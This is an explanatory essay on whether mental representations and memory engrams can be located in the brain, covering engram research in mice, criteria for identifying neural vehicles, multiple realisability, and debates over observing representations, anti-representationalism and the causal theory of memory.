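# Whether mental representations can be located in the brain, and what the search for the engram shows

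## What it would mean to find a representation in the brain

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and guides thought or behaviour because it stands for that thing. Remembering a face or following a rule seems to require one. Neuroscientists and philosophers have asked whether such states have a location in the brain, and they have pursued the question furthest for memory. There they are looking for the engram, or memory trace, which is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves behind and that makes later recall possible. Some researchers hold that they have already found engrams and switched them off and on again, while others think the search rests on a mistaken idea of what a memory is.

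A mouse explores an unfamiliar box and gets a mild electric shock through the floor. When an experimenter puts it back in the box the next day, it freezes, as frightened mice do. In a different box, it sniffs about as usual. The mouse has evidently learned something about the first box and kept it overnight. Finding this simple memory would mean correctly identifying something in the brain as what the mouse kept.

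A neuron, or nerve cell, fires when it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its length. Its firing makes other neurons more or less likely to fire by acting across synapses, the junctions between neurons, which can be strong or weak. A brain region is an area of tissue that anatomists identify by its position, cells and connections. In the mouse, two important regions are the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories of places and events, and the amygdala, which takes part in learning what to fear.

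Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of any representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing or pattern that represents, as ink is the vehicle of a written word. The content is what the representation is about. In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, the philosopher Caitlin Mace complains that her colleagues have worked hard on content but left vehicles vague, so that "vehicle" may mean neurons, spikes, chemical processes or some other pattern of activity. Content can also be hard to determine. The mouse's memory is presumably about the box, but freezing alone does not show whether it is about the whole box, its smell or the feel of the floor. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for single neurons in the visual cortex. A neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge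 in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and the correlation fits all three equally well.

### Structure, activity or abstract pattern

On one answer, the memory is a lasting structure, left in the tissue by the shock. Most neuroscientists have looked for it at the synapses, following the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 theory that learning alters the strength of connections. The engram is then the resulting pattern of strengths. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) considers two rival theories, on which the memory could be stored in molecules inside the neurons, such as RNA or chemical marks on the DNA, or in a particular group of cells and the wiring among them. All of these would be present even while the mouse is asleep and remembering nothing.

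The word *engram* belongs to this tradition. Richard Semon, a German zoologist, coined it in *Die Mneme* (1904), which was translated into English as *The Mneme* (1921). He defined an engram as "the enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance produced by a stimulus", where irritable substance means living tissue that responds to stimulation. According to *The Emergent Engram*, he invented a word because everyday ones carried unwanted associations, and he declined to say what the modification consisted of because the physiology of his day could not establish it. He also used the terms engraphy, for the formation of an engram, and ecphory, for its reactivation by a cue. Larner (2025) discusses both in *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*. An editorial also titled *The Emergent Engram* notes that Semon meant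 *engram* to cover heredity too, which he believed to be the same phenomenon as memory.

Modern summaries are often more specific than Semon was. In *Memory engrams* (2020), the neuroscientists Josselyn and Tonegawa credit him with proposing that an experience activates a subset of cells, which then undergo lasting changes, but his definition doesn't mention cells. Engram cells are neurons that are active during learning, changed by it, and active again at recall. The idea is important today because of much later experiments on mice.

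Another answer is that the representation is an episode of activity. While the mouse looks at the box, certain neurons in its visual system fire at certain rates, and on this view their joint firing is the representation. It lasts only as long as the firing does, and it need not leave anything behind in the tissue.

The remaining candidate is a geometric pattern in the activity of many neurons. Suppose electrodes record three neurons, which fire 5, 0 and 12 times a second when the mouse is in the box. Those numbers fix a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron. With a thousand neurons, the space has a thousand axes and the arithmetic works the same way. Baker and colleagues note that researchers often treat a representation as a list of numbers like this, called a vector. The vector only redescribes the firing, but one can go further and say that the representation lies in the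 geometry. For example, the points for the dangerous box might sit far from the points for harmless ones, or a particular direction in the space might separate danger from safety. A second mouse could show the same geometry with quite different neurons, and so could the first mouse a month later. These cases would then share a pattern that can be described mathematically but not by listing the cells.

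Memory storage favours the view that a representation is a lasting structure in the brain. Between its two visits to the box, the mouse eats, sleeps and runs about its cage, and the pattern of firing from the box probably doesn't continue throughout. Whatever stores what the mouse learned has to survive when that firing stops. Josselyn and Tonegawa reason in this way when they write that the persistence of memory suggests a stored representation from which the brain can later reconstruct the event. This is an inference from behaviour, and it is stronger the longer the gap, because a loop of neurons that keep one another firing might hold a memory for a few seconds, but hardly for a month. The inference doesn't identify which structure stores the memory.

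The argument also does not imply that the structure alone is a memory. Larner quotes the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, who holds that the engram is "not yet a memory" and that a memory emerges only when the engram interacts with a cue. Mace and colleagues go further and identify the memory with the process of recall, which the enduring changes only make possible. On either account, a memory also requires brain activity when the mouse re-enters the box.

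Perception, by contrast, gives a reason to look for representations in the firing of neurons. As the mouse turns its head, the scene shifts from moment to moment, and firing can change fast enough to keep up, while new connections grow too slowly. A structure that stays the same whether the mouse is looking at the box or sleeping also cannot account for the difference between seeing the box and not seeing it. The contrast is one of degree, though. Mace and colleagues cite a proposal by Nikolay Kukushkin and Thomas Carew that memory is a hierarchy of processes on different timescales, from brief bursts of enzyme activity through slower changes in gene expression to stable changes in structure. Someone who accepts this proposal will expect one memory to have several vehicles, some at the same time and some in succession.

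### Physical, in one place, the same in every brain

"The memory is in the brain" can mean that the memory is something physical, that it sits in one small place, or that it is the same type of physical thing in every brain that has it. People often confuse these claims, and so mistake evidence against a single location or a single physical type for evidence that there is nothing physical to find.

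*The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes Semon as placing the engram along "the whole tract" through which excitation flows, including nerve cells and fibres, rather than at a single point. The psychologist Karl Lashley later cut into the brains of rodents and could not find where a learned task was stored. His failure was evidence against a small, separate store, and *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* treats it as support for memories that depend on circuits working together. A distributed trace is still a physical change that experience produces and that guides later behaviour, even though no single part of it is the whole trace. It may also share parts with other traces. Mace and colleagues compare a neuron that belongs to two groups to a drummer who plays in both a rock band and a jazz quartet.

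Comparing memories across brains requires a distinction between types and tokens. A type is a kind and a token is a single instance of it, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of one type of letter, the "a". Applied to the mind, token identity is the claim that each particular memory, such as this mouse's present fear of this box, is some physical state. Type identity is the stronger claim that wherever a memory of that kind occurs, the same kind of physical state occurs. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in the mid-twentieth century that mental processes are brain processes. Hilary Putnam replied that a psychological kind such as pain can be realised by many different physical states, and so cannot be identical with any one of them. This argument from multiple realisability counts against type identity but not against token identity. If two mice keep their fear of the same box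 in different synapses, or one in synapses and the other in molecules, each mouse's memory is still a physical state.

Mace and colleagues offer a biological reason to expect such variety. All organisms keep genetic information in one format because parents have to pass it on in a form their offspring can use. A memory mostly stays in the brain that formed it, so there has been no comparable evolutionary pressure toward a single format. They also appeal to degeneracy, in which different physical arrangements do the same job. Even in the stomatogastric ganglion of crustaceans, a well-studied circuit of about thirty neurons, researchers have not been able to infer the circuit's few functions from its parts, in large part because of degeneracy.

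How far type identity holds depends on how finely one defines the types. Two mice could differ in every synapse that their learning altered and still both depend on the amygdala for their fear, so they would share a type at the scale of regions but not at the scale of synapses.

### What counts as evidence

Mace gives four criteria that neuroscientists use in practice when they claim to have found a vehicle. The first is observation, which means that the pattern must occur when the state does. The second is negative alteration, which means that blocking or impairing the pattern must reliably reduce the behaviour used to measure the state. The third is positive alteration, which means that recreating the pattern must reliably produce that behaviour, independently of any behavioural training. The fourth is integration, which means that the hypothesis must fit all the other available evidence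 about both the proposed vehicle and the mental capacity.

Mace credits the list to common practice. Its closest published counterpart comes from the laboratory of the neurobiologist Alcino Silva at the University of California, Los Angeles. Matiasz, Wood and colleagues (2018), in *ResearchMaps.org for integrating and planning research*, with Silva as senior author, sort tests of a causal connection between A and B into positive interventions, which increase A, negative interventions, which decrease it, and non-interventions, which measure A and B as A changes on its own. Integration then combines the results. Apart from its labels, the scheme is nearly the same as Mace's. *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* traces its principles to earlier work by Silva with Anthony Landreth, John Bickle and Klaus-Robert Müller, and *Revolutions in Neuroscience* reports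 that Silva and his co-authors developed their framework by analysing landmark papers on the molecular basis of cognition. The tests therefore come from the practice of successful laboratories rather than from a theory of representation.

For observation, researchers record brain activity. For negative alteration, they study the effects of lesions (damaged or removed brain tissue) or silence chosen cells. For positive alteration, they stimulate the brain with electrodes or use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off.

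*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle 2021) describes experiments that applied two of the tests. Researchers raised the level of CREB, a protein that controls gene activity, in about 15 per cent of the neurons in one part of the amygdala, and then taught the mice to fear a tone. At recall, the treated neurons were three to four times more likely than their untreated neighbours to show signs of recent activity. This is observation, but not purely so, because the researchers had already made the treated neurons more likely to be active. In a later experiment, they killed the treated neurons after learning, and the fear response disappeared. Killing a similar portion of randomly selected neurons had no effect, which rules out the explanation that any damage of that size would have removed the response.

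Each test has a weakness that the others help to offset. A pattern may accompany fear of the box because something else causes both. Silencing cells may stop a mouse from freezing by making it restless, and stimulating them may produce freezing by triggering fear directly, without any memory of the box. Matiasz and colleagues stress the more general risk that an intervention on A also disturbs some third thing, C, and that C causes the change in B that the experimenter attributes to A. Watching an undisturbed animal guards against this because it shows whether A and B also go together without the intervention.

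Their method of scoring evidence quantifies the value of varied experiments. An experiment can favour one of three verdicts: A promotes B, A suppresses B, or there is no connection. For each of four classes of experiment (interventions and non-interventions, each positive or negative), the method estimates the probability of a verdict as (1 + x)/(3 + n), where n is the number of experiments in that class and x is the number that favoured the verdict. With no experiments, every verdict starts at one third. The method averages each verdict's estimates over the four classes and rescales the largest average so that complete ignorance scores 0 and certainty would score 1. Four agreeing experiments that all silence the same cells score 1/7, or about 0.14, while four agreeing experiments, one from each class, score 0.25. Silencing alone would always score below 0.25, however many times a laboratory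 repeated it.

The tests also correspond to different ideas of what a representation is. Baker and colleagues separate states that only carry information from states that the system uses. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, so on the most permissive definition it represents excitement. Observation can show only that a state carries information. The two kinds of alteration provide evidence about use, because they show whether the pattern affects what the animal does. They don't settle whether use is enough to make the pattern a representation. A reader of Mace's essay asked her what the word "representation" adds once an experimenter has established a pattern's causal role. She conceded that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation, but she thought that talk of representation is still useful because it connects processes inside the animal to things outside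 it.

In addition to the four tests, Mace adopts a requirement from the philosopher Rosa Cao that researchers be able to re-identify the vehicle. They must show that a pattern they find at another time, in another brain or with another tool is the same pattern. A result from one mouse might reflect a quirk of the animal or of the method. Researchers can re-identify a pattern across time by recording repeatedly over weeks, across brains by comparing individuals, and across tools by replicating the result with different techniques. Mace also suggests persistence as a criterion for some vehicles; it suits a stored structure far better than a passing pattern of activity.

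The re-identification criterion is hard to satisfy because it presupposes knowing what to look for. If a second technique picks out the same group of neurons plus twenty more, it may have drawn the boundary of the vehicle more accurately, or it may have picked out a different vehicle. Researchers commonly respond by coarse-graining, which means ignoring details such as which cells fired so that two patterns count as the same. For example, they might define a group by the percentage of neurons active in a region. Two mice will match much more easily by that standard, but Mace objects that the match cannot show whether the vehicle is the cells, their synapses or the molecules inside them.

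Anyone who denies type identity, and holds that two mice store the same fear in physically different ways, has to explain what makes it the same fear or give up re-identifying representations across brains. Mace and colleagues propose to define the engram by what it does, as a recurring causal pattern that links a learning event to later behaviour and that different structures can realise. This definition gives the two mice something in common, but an experimenter who has found the engram in one can no longer infer where to look in the other.

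## Philosophical positions on what a neural representation is

Whether two mice that fear the same box share a physical state depends on how finely one sorts such states. Philosophers debated this question about sensations long before anyone raised it about engrams. U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), and Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), proposed that sensations are brain processes in the same way that lightning is an electrical discharge. People used the word "lightning" correctly for centuries without knowing any physics, so the identity had to be discovered and did not follow from the word's meaning. Smart defended the identity of sensations with brain processes mainly on the grounds that it was simpler. If sensations only accompanied brain processes, science would need a separate law to tie each kind of sensation to its process, and these laws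 would explain nothing else.

Place left memory out of the identity theory because he thought that knowing, believing and remembering were dispositions to behave. On his view, "she remembers the rule" describes what she would do in various circumstances. David Armstrong extended the theory in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). A glass is disposed to shatter because of its molecular structure. Armstrong held that mental dispositions likewise have a physical basis, and he identified the mental state with that basis. On this account, a memory could be identical to a brain state.

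Putnam's objection from multiple realisation, in *Psychological Predicates* (1967), was that creatures as different as mammals and octopuses may both be hungry while their brains are in different states. Jerry Fodor generalised the point in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about monetary exchange, yet people pay with coins, banknotes and signatures on cheques, and no physical description covers all of these and nothing else. Fodor concluded that psychologists could have laws about memory even if no single kind of brain state corresponded to it.

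William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), replied that the objection describes mental states in less detail than brain states. Philosophers count hunger in a mammal and in an octopus as the same state, although the two animals behave differently when hungry, but count their brains as different because of small differences in tissue. The mismatch shrinks if both are described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists already use broad types of brain state and brain area when they map corresponding areas in different species and study the monkey's visual system to learn about the human one. David Lewis had suggested another reply in 1969. He restricted the identity between mental states and brain states to a species, so that pain in humans is one brain state and pain in octopuses another. But if individual mice also differ, the identity theorist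 has to restrict the claim to one mouse, and then perhaps to one mouse in one week, which leaves little of the idea that a type of mental state is a type of brain state.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), ask which physical differences count as multiple realisation. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not realise "corkscrew" in two ways, because colour plays no part in pulling corks. A corkscrew with two levers and one with a plain handle do, because they pull corks differently. By this standard, two mice that store a fear memory in different synapses of the same kind, strengthened by the same process, are probably like the corkscrews of different colours. If one mouse used synapses and the other used molecules inside its neurons, that would be multiple realisation. Whether two brains realise a memory in different ways is therefore partly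 an empirical question, and a list of which cells differ between them does not settle it.

### Carrying information and using it

Suppose an experimenter finds a pattern of firing in a mouse's hippocampus that occurs when the mouse is in a dangerous box and not when it is in a safe one. Researchers can train a statistical procedure called a decoder on recordings paired with known circumstances, then use it to guess the circumstances from new recordings. Even if a decoder can guess from the hippocampus which box the mouse is in, whether the hippocampus represents the box depends on how demanding a definition of representation one adopts.

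Baker and colleagues place a middle level between the lowest demand, that a state carry information, and the highest, that the brain use it. At this middle level, the information must be relevant to the animal's goals and in a format that some later process could read. The retina shows the difference between the lower two levels. Its output contains enough information to identify an object, since the rest of the visual system has no other source, but the information is so mixed up with lighting, position and angle that a simple decoder cannot extract it. A linear decoder adds up the activity of the neurons with a fixed weight for each. Researchers often take its success as a sign of a usable format because they assume that neurons downstream can perform similar sums. This assumption may be too strict, because single neurons can do more complicated things, or too generous, because each neuron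 receives input from only some of the others.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give exact definitions of several of these relations. They imagine a person who looks at apples and decides which to eat. The feature of interest, *s*, is ripeness, *r* is some neural response, and *n* is any other feature, such as the colour of the wrapper. Entropy, written *H*, measures how uncertain a variable is. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A bar means "given", so *H*(*r*|*s*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the ripeness is known. They then define:

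- sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes;
- specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that ripeness accounts for;
- invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*) / *H*(*r*|*s*), which is 1 when the other feature makes no difference to the response once ripeness is fixed.

Suppose half the apples are ripe, so *H*(*s*) is 1 bit. The response takes four values equally often, so *H*(*r*) is 2 bits. Two of the values occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones, so the response shows whether an apple is ripe, and *I*(*s*;*r*) is 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, but specificity is only 0.5, because half the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness. If that half is random noise, invariance to the wrapper is 1. If it depends entirely on whether the wrapper is red or green, invariance is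 0. A decoder for ripeness would be perfect in both cases, so its success would not show whether the neurons were also responding to wrappers.

Leaving out a relevant feature can mislead more seriously. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. To separate the two, Pohl and colleagues recommend including some apples that stay green when ripe. Similarly, a decoder that tells two boxes apart may rely on activity related only to their smell.

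Representing something also cannot consist only of carrying information about it, because that information is greatest at the senses. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, a later stage in a causal chain can never carry more information about the source than an earlier one. If the most informative state were the best representation, the retina would represent faces better than any area further into the brain. Along the way, the signals become more specific, more invariant and easier to read.

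Even a perfectly sensitive, specific and invariant response might have no role in later processing. Pohl and colleagues' remaining dimension, functionality, requires that later processes get their information about the feature from this response. They describe two ways a response could pass every test of correlation without being functional. Activity could spill over from the neurons involved in the task into a neighbouring area that has no role in it. An area could also respond to the person's choice after it is made, and so carry information about ripeness only because the person eats ripe apples. An experimenter would be able to decode ripeness from the activity in both areas.

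Careful observation can rule out some explanations for a match between neural activity and what subjects report. In an experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, Bradley and colleagues (1998) showed subjects a picture of a transparent cylinder that seems to switch its direction of rotation, although the picture favours neither direction. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicted which direction the subjects would report. The picture could not explain this match because it was ambiguous throughout, but other activity that nobody recorded could. Pohl and colleagues therefore put most weight on interventions that change the neural response while keeping the stimulus and task the same.

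The lower levels are still useful. An engineer building a prosthetic arm can use any signal that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain uses it. A decoder's failure does not show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the decoder or the recording method cannot pick up.

The higher levels also allow for error, which seems essential to representing anything. People often see faces in electrical sockets. If the brain area that responds to faces also responds to sockets, then at the lowest level it represents "face or socket" and is never wrong. The response to a socket counts as a mistake only if we assume that the area has a function, such as helping to find other people, or show that the activity causes behaviour suited to a face.

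### Whether anyone has observed one

Neuroscientists have met the most demanding of these standards many times, according to Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*. Their argument about sensory representations runs as follows:

1. A sensory representation is a signal that carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a range of signals that map systematically onto a range of outside states, and guides behaviour.
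2. Experimenters have found signals with all of these properties in many neural systems, using independent techniques.
3. When experimenters can observe and manipulate something in these ways, it is as real as neurons and their spikes.
4. So neural representations are real, and no longer merely something that a theory assumes.

They give a parallel argument for motor representations, which correlate with a future movement and bring it about. They also count as representations signals that outlast their stimulus, such as the firing of prefrontal neurons while an animal keeps something in mind. They take as their model the nineteenth-century dispute over whether nerve fibres form one continuous net or consist of separate cells. Better stains and the electron microscope resolved it, and researchers could check that these tools worked without first taking a side. In *Neural Representations Are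 Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini adds that neuroscientists were already assuming representations in the nineteenth century, well before cognitive psychology took up the idea.

The conclusion of *Neural Representations Observed* is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Thomson and Piccinini say that they are not explaining what is distinctive about mental representations, such as the ability to think about unicorns or numbers. Their criteria also concern signals, so they suit a passing pattern of activity better than a dormant memory trace. The evidence that the brain uses these signals is sometimes mixed too. In a note, they acknowledge that removing the primary motor cortex sometimes leaves movement largely intact and impairs the learning of movements instead.

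Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, objects to the word "observe". She accepts that an electrode beside a neuron arguably lets a researcher observe its activity. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a researcher infers the activity from changes in blood oxygen, using statistics and assumptions about how the brain divides up tasks. But even with the electrode, the researcher observes only activity, and must apply criteria like those in the first premise to judge that it is a representation. These criteria are a small theory of representation. Drayson therefore argues that if observation must be free of theory, nobody has observed a representation. If observation includes using theory to draw inferences from data, scientists have observed representations only in the sense that their best theories imply them, which was already the usual reason for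 believing in them.

Drayson treats the argument from manipulation similarly. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that experimenters may believe in electrons, whatever their theory of electrons, because they can change a metal ball's charge by spraying electrons at it. Bence Nanay applied this reasoning to the representations that control reaching and grasping. Drayson replies that the experimenters Nanay cites moved and resized the objects that people reached for, and only inferred that a representation had changed. Thomson and Piccinini have better examples, including experiments in which researchers shifted monkeys' eye movements by stimulating motion-sensitive neurons. Drayson grants that these experiments manipulate neurons directly and specifically, but denies that they support a belief in representations independently of theory.

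Drayson allows that representations may be real. Scientists accept many things because a well-supported theory implies them, and she thinks the experiments may well support representational theories in this way. She objects to the claim that this evidence ends the debate. Thomson and Piccinini's own definition gives her some support. They say that a system represents something partly because it has the *function* of producing signals that carry information about it, and an electrode does not detect a function on any account of what functions are.

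Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, accepts that scientists should be able to observe representations, but looks for structural representations and reports finding none. A structural representation resembles its target in the way a map resembles a terrain. Many philosophers who want representations to play a causal role in the brain rely on this kind, because it explains how content could have effects. If a map's shape both guides a traveller and determines what the map represents, then changing what it represents also changes the traveller's route.

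Facchin argues that nobody has observed a neural structural representation, because no known pattern of neural activity satisfies all four conditions for being one. He takes these conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. First, the parts of the vehicle must correspond one to one with parts of the target, and a relation among the vehicle's parts must mirror a relation among the target's parts. Second, this similarity must guide action, so that a better match makes success more likely. Third, the similarity must be able to guide action even when the target is absent, as a map of Tokyo can guide planning in Buenos Aires. Fourth, the user of the representation must be able to detect errors.

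A single neuron's response does not resemble the structure of its target, because it has no obvious parts to match to the target's parts. Neuroscientists do not claim, for example, that the first spike in a series stands for the left end of a bar and the second for the right. Cortical maps look more promising, because neighbouring patches of the cortex respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the body, and the layout of neurons in the visual cortex preserves, with distortion, the layout of the scene. But Facchin argues that the brain makes no use of this layout, since moving the neurons while keeping all of their connections and responses should leave behaviour unchanged.

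Facchin supports the thought experiment with a real experiment. Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors that sent signals to the part of the cortex that handles touch. In some rats the wiring followed the body map, so that a sensor at the front sent signals to the area for the head, and in others it did not. All the rats eventually located the infrared light well, but those with orderly wiring learned faster. Facchin admits that the comparison is imperfect, because changing the wiring also changed which sensors fed which neurons. The faster learning is also a difficulty for his argument. He asks why a representational similarity should matter only during learning, but if orderly wiring helps an animal learn, it does affect success for a time.

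The complaint about layout doesn't apply to the map of space in the hippocampus, because the relevant relation there is which neurons tend to activate which, and this affects what happens next. Facchin instead objects that the neurons in the hippocampus that respond to places also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one to one with places. A useful map can contain some errors and distortions, as maps of underground railways do, but he thinks a map on which nearly every dot stood for several cities would not be a map.

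A defender can answer that Facchin has chosen the wrong parts. Suppose that one neuron's firing rate is the sum of two quantities and another's is their difference. If the rates are 8 and 2, the quantities must be 5 and 3. Neither neuron corresponds to a single quantity, but their two rates together determine both exactly. The correspondence would then hold between the target and joint states of the population. Facchin also rejects a version of this view, on which the whole space of a population's possible responses resembles a whole domain of targets, because his definition requires a single vehicle to resemble its target. Someone who thinks of representation geometrically has little reason to accept that requirement. Facchin's conclusion also does not affect the more modest idea that a neuron's firing signals the presence of something, as a smoke alarm does.

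### Whole populations and the status of content

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston starts from neurons that respond to several things at once. He argues against what he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", the view that distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and act on one another in the order an algorithm specifies. He finds it clearly stated in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). The view holds that every content in the algorithm has its own separate physical vehicle, and that every step corresponds to a causal interaction between two of these vehicles.

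In areas such as the prefrontal cortex, many neurons respond to a mixture of task variables, including the colour of a stimulus, its motion and the animal's upcoming choice. Researchers therefore analyse the population as a whole. In principal components analysis, they use measurements of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together to find the axis of population activity along which the recordings vary most, then another that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A few axes may account for most of the variation among hundreds of neurons. Researchers can then plot each trial as a path through the space defined by these few axes and see how the path changes with the colour or motion.

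Burnston argues that the explanation rests on these paths. Colour and motion don't have separate groups of neurons, since every neuron contributes to the path and each variable influences the whole of it. If so, contents don't have separate vehicles whose interactions could correspond to steps in the algorithm. Burnston is still a realist about vehicles. He takes a vehicle to be a pattern in the population's activity, and he tells vehicles apart by the distinguishable effects of different task variables on that activity.

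The argument depends on how closely the analysis matches what the brain does. A principal component is an axis that a researcher calculates from how the recordings vary, and other neurons may not respond to position along that axis. Burnston's conclusion is therefore conditional on such analyses describing how the population works. It also applies best where mixed responses are common, and does not rule out a clearer division of labour elsewhere in the brain.

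Burnston and Shea agree that content is real. Shea holds that a vehicle gets its content from a relation to the world, such as a correlation or a resemblance, that the system uses to perform a task. Frances Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), is a realist about vehicles only. She thinks that a complete computational theory specifies which physical states are the vehicles and which mathematical function they compute. For example, certain cells in early vision might compute a particular smoothing of their input, and they would compute the same function if they had evolved in the ear. Egan calls the claim that these cells represent edges in a scene an "intentional gloss", which scientists add to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain. She considers the gloss useful but thinks it describes no further fact about the brain.

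Egan's position is appealing because it removes the need to explain how a piece of tissue comes to be *about* something. On this view, strictly speaking, it isn't. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that researchers cannot identify the vehicles without assigning them contents. Experimenters begin with a variable of interest, such as the onset of a cue, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. They provisionally treat a signal as representing the variable, then test and revise that hypothesis. In the process they may decide that the vehicle is spike timing rather than spike rate, or a whole circuit rather than a cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if assigning content guides every stage of identifying the vehicle, it is arbitrary to include the vehicle in the theory but not the content. They expect Egan's position to turn into either pragmatism about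 both vehicles and contents or realism about both.

Egan could reply that a scientist may need something to make a discovery without its being part of what she discovers, as a prospector may need a map to find gold. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished science might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they think this is a poor reason to ignore how the science works now. Their stronger point is that if two researchers who start from different contents would draw the boundaries of the vehicle differently, and nothing in the brain favours either boundary, then the vehicle depends on their interests too. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers who start from different contents eventually identify the same vehicle.

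Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that philosophers should stop trying to say what representation is and ask what purpose the concept serves for scientists. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of gears that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers worked out what one pin and slot in it did by treating its motion as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. They projected a structure they understood onto one they did not. Neuroscientists do the same when they call the hippocampus a map. The projection can help them find the hippocampus's causal structure, whether or not it meets a philosophical definition of representation.

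Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, give a different defense of using the word "representation" loosely. Pressing on a closed eye produces spots of light because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because only their response to light helps to explain vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that nobody can specify in advance which neural properties will count as representations, because nobody yet knows what a good explanation of memory or decision-making will look like. This is reasonable advice for experimenters, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular claim to have found a memory is true, since that depends on what the claim means.

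### Explaining behaviour without representations

Some philosophers would drop representations altogether. Tim van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), based his case on James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. An engineer today might design a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates how far to adjust the valve, but Watt's governor adjusts the valve without these steps.

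If θ is the angle of the arms and ω is the speed of the engine, the arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

where *n* is the gear ratio, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* depends on friction. The first term on the right throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. The speed of the engine depends in turn on the valve, and so on θ. Each quantity is changing the other all the time, and there are no separate steps of measuring and calculating.

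When the engine runs steadily, the angle of the governor's arms corresponds to its speed, so it is natural to say that the angle represents the speed. Setting the rates of change to zero gives cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²), which means that a faster engine produces a wider angle. But when the speed changes, the arms lag behind and swing past their resting angle, so this simple correspondence fails exactly when the governor has to correct the speed. Van Gelder concluded that "representation" is the wrong concept for such a close mutual influence, and suggested that much of cognition might resemble the governor. Anthony Chemero, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), develops this idea for animals and their surroundings. He argues that once scientists have equations describing how the two interact, calling one of the variables a representation adds nothing to what they can predict.

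Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that correlations in the brain cannot by themselves produce content. They claim that the only kind of information recognised in natural science is correlation, as when the number of rings in a tree correlates with its age. Correlation is not enough for content, they argue, because anything with content can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, and a correlation cannot. They think that creatures acquire content only through shared practices such as language, and that simpler minds respond to things without representing them.

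Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the governor's arms do represent the engine's speed, because they carry information about it and the valve uses their angle to correct it. The arms would also seem to meet Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, if anything the governor does counts as behaviour. Bechtel's reply answers the counterexample, but it sets a rather low bar for what counts as a representation. Thomson and Piccinini see no conflict between dynamical and representational descriptions, because they regard neural representations as states of a dynamical system that is closely tied to the body and its surroundings. Burnston's account of paths through population activity, for example, is both dynamical and representational.

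The best reply is that the governor can respond only to the engine's present speed, which acts on it continuously. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), called some problems "representation-hungry" because they require sensitivity to what is absent, non-existent or highly abstract. Baker and colleagues give the example of activity in a mouse's hippocampus that seems to trace a path through a maze that the mouse has never taken. Nothing in the surroundings guides such activity. Memory belongs in this class because the shock is over by the time the mouse freezes, so something has to make up for its absence.

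Hutto and Myin can accept that the shock changed the mouse's brain and that this change now makes it freeze in the box where it was shocked. But they deny that the change is about the shock or has content that could be true or false. Philosophers who derive content from function reply that a state whose function is to track danger can perform that function badly, which is enough for error. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution can direct a response at a target, but deny that this amounts to content. The mouse's behaviour offers some evidence. A fixed link between the box and freezing would be enough to explain a mouse that only froze, but a state that stands for the danger and can guide many different actions would explain more if the mouse also avoided a new corridor leading to the box, or stopped fearing the box after learning that the shocks had ended.

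### Whether remembering needs a stored trace

Both sides in that dispute assume that the shock left some lasting change. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in *Remembering* (1966) that the concept of remembering requires one. They imagined a man who sees a car accident and later loses all memory of it after a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist who knows nothing about him then persuades his audience, including the man, that they were once in an accident, and the details happen to match. The man now has an accurate belief about something he witnessed, but he doesn't remember it, because seeing it played no part in producing the belief.

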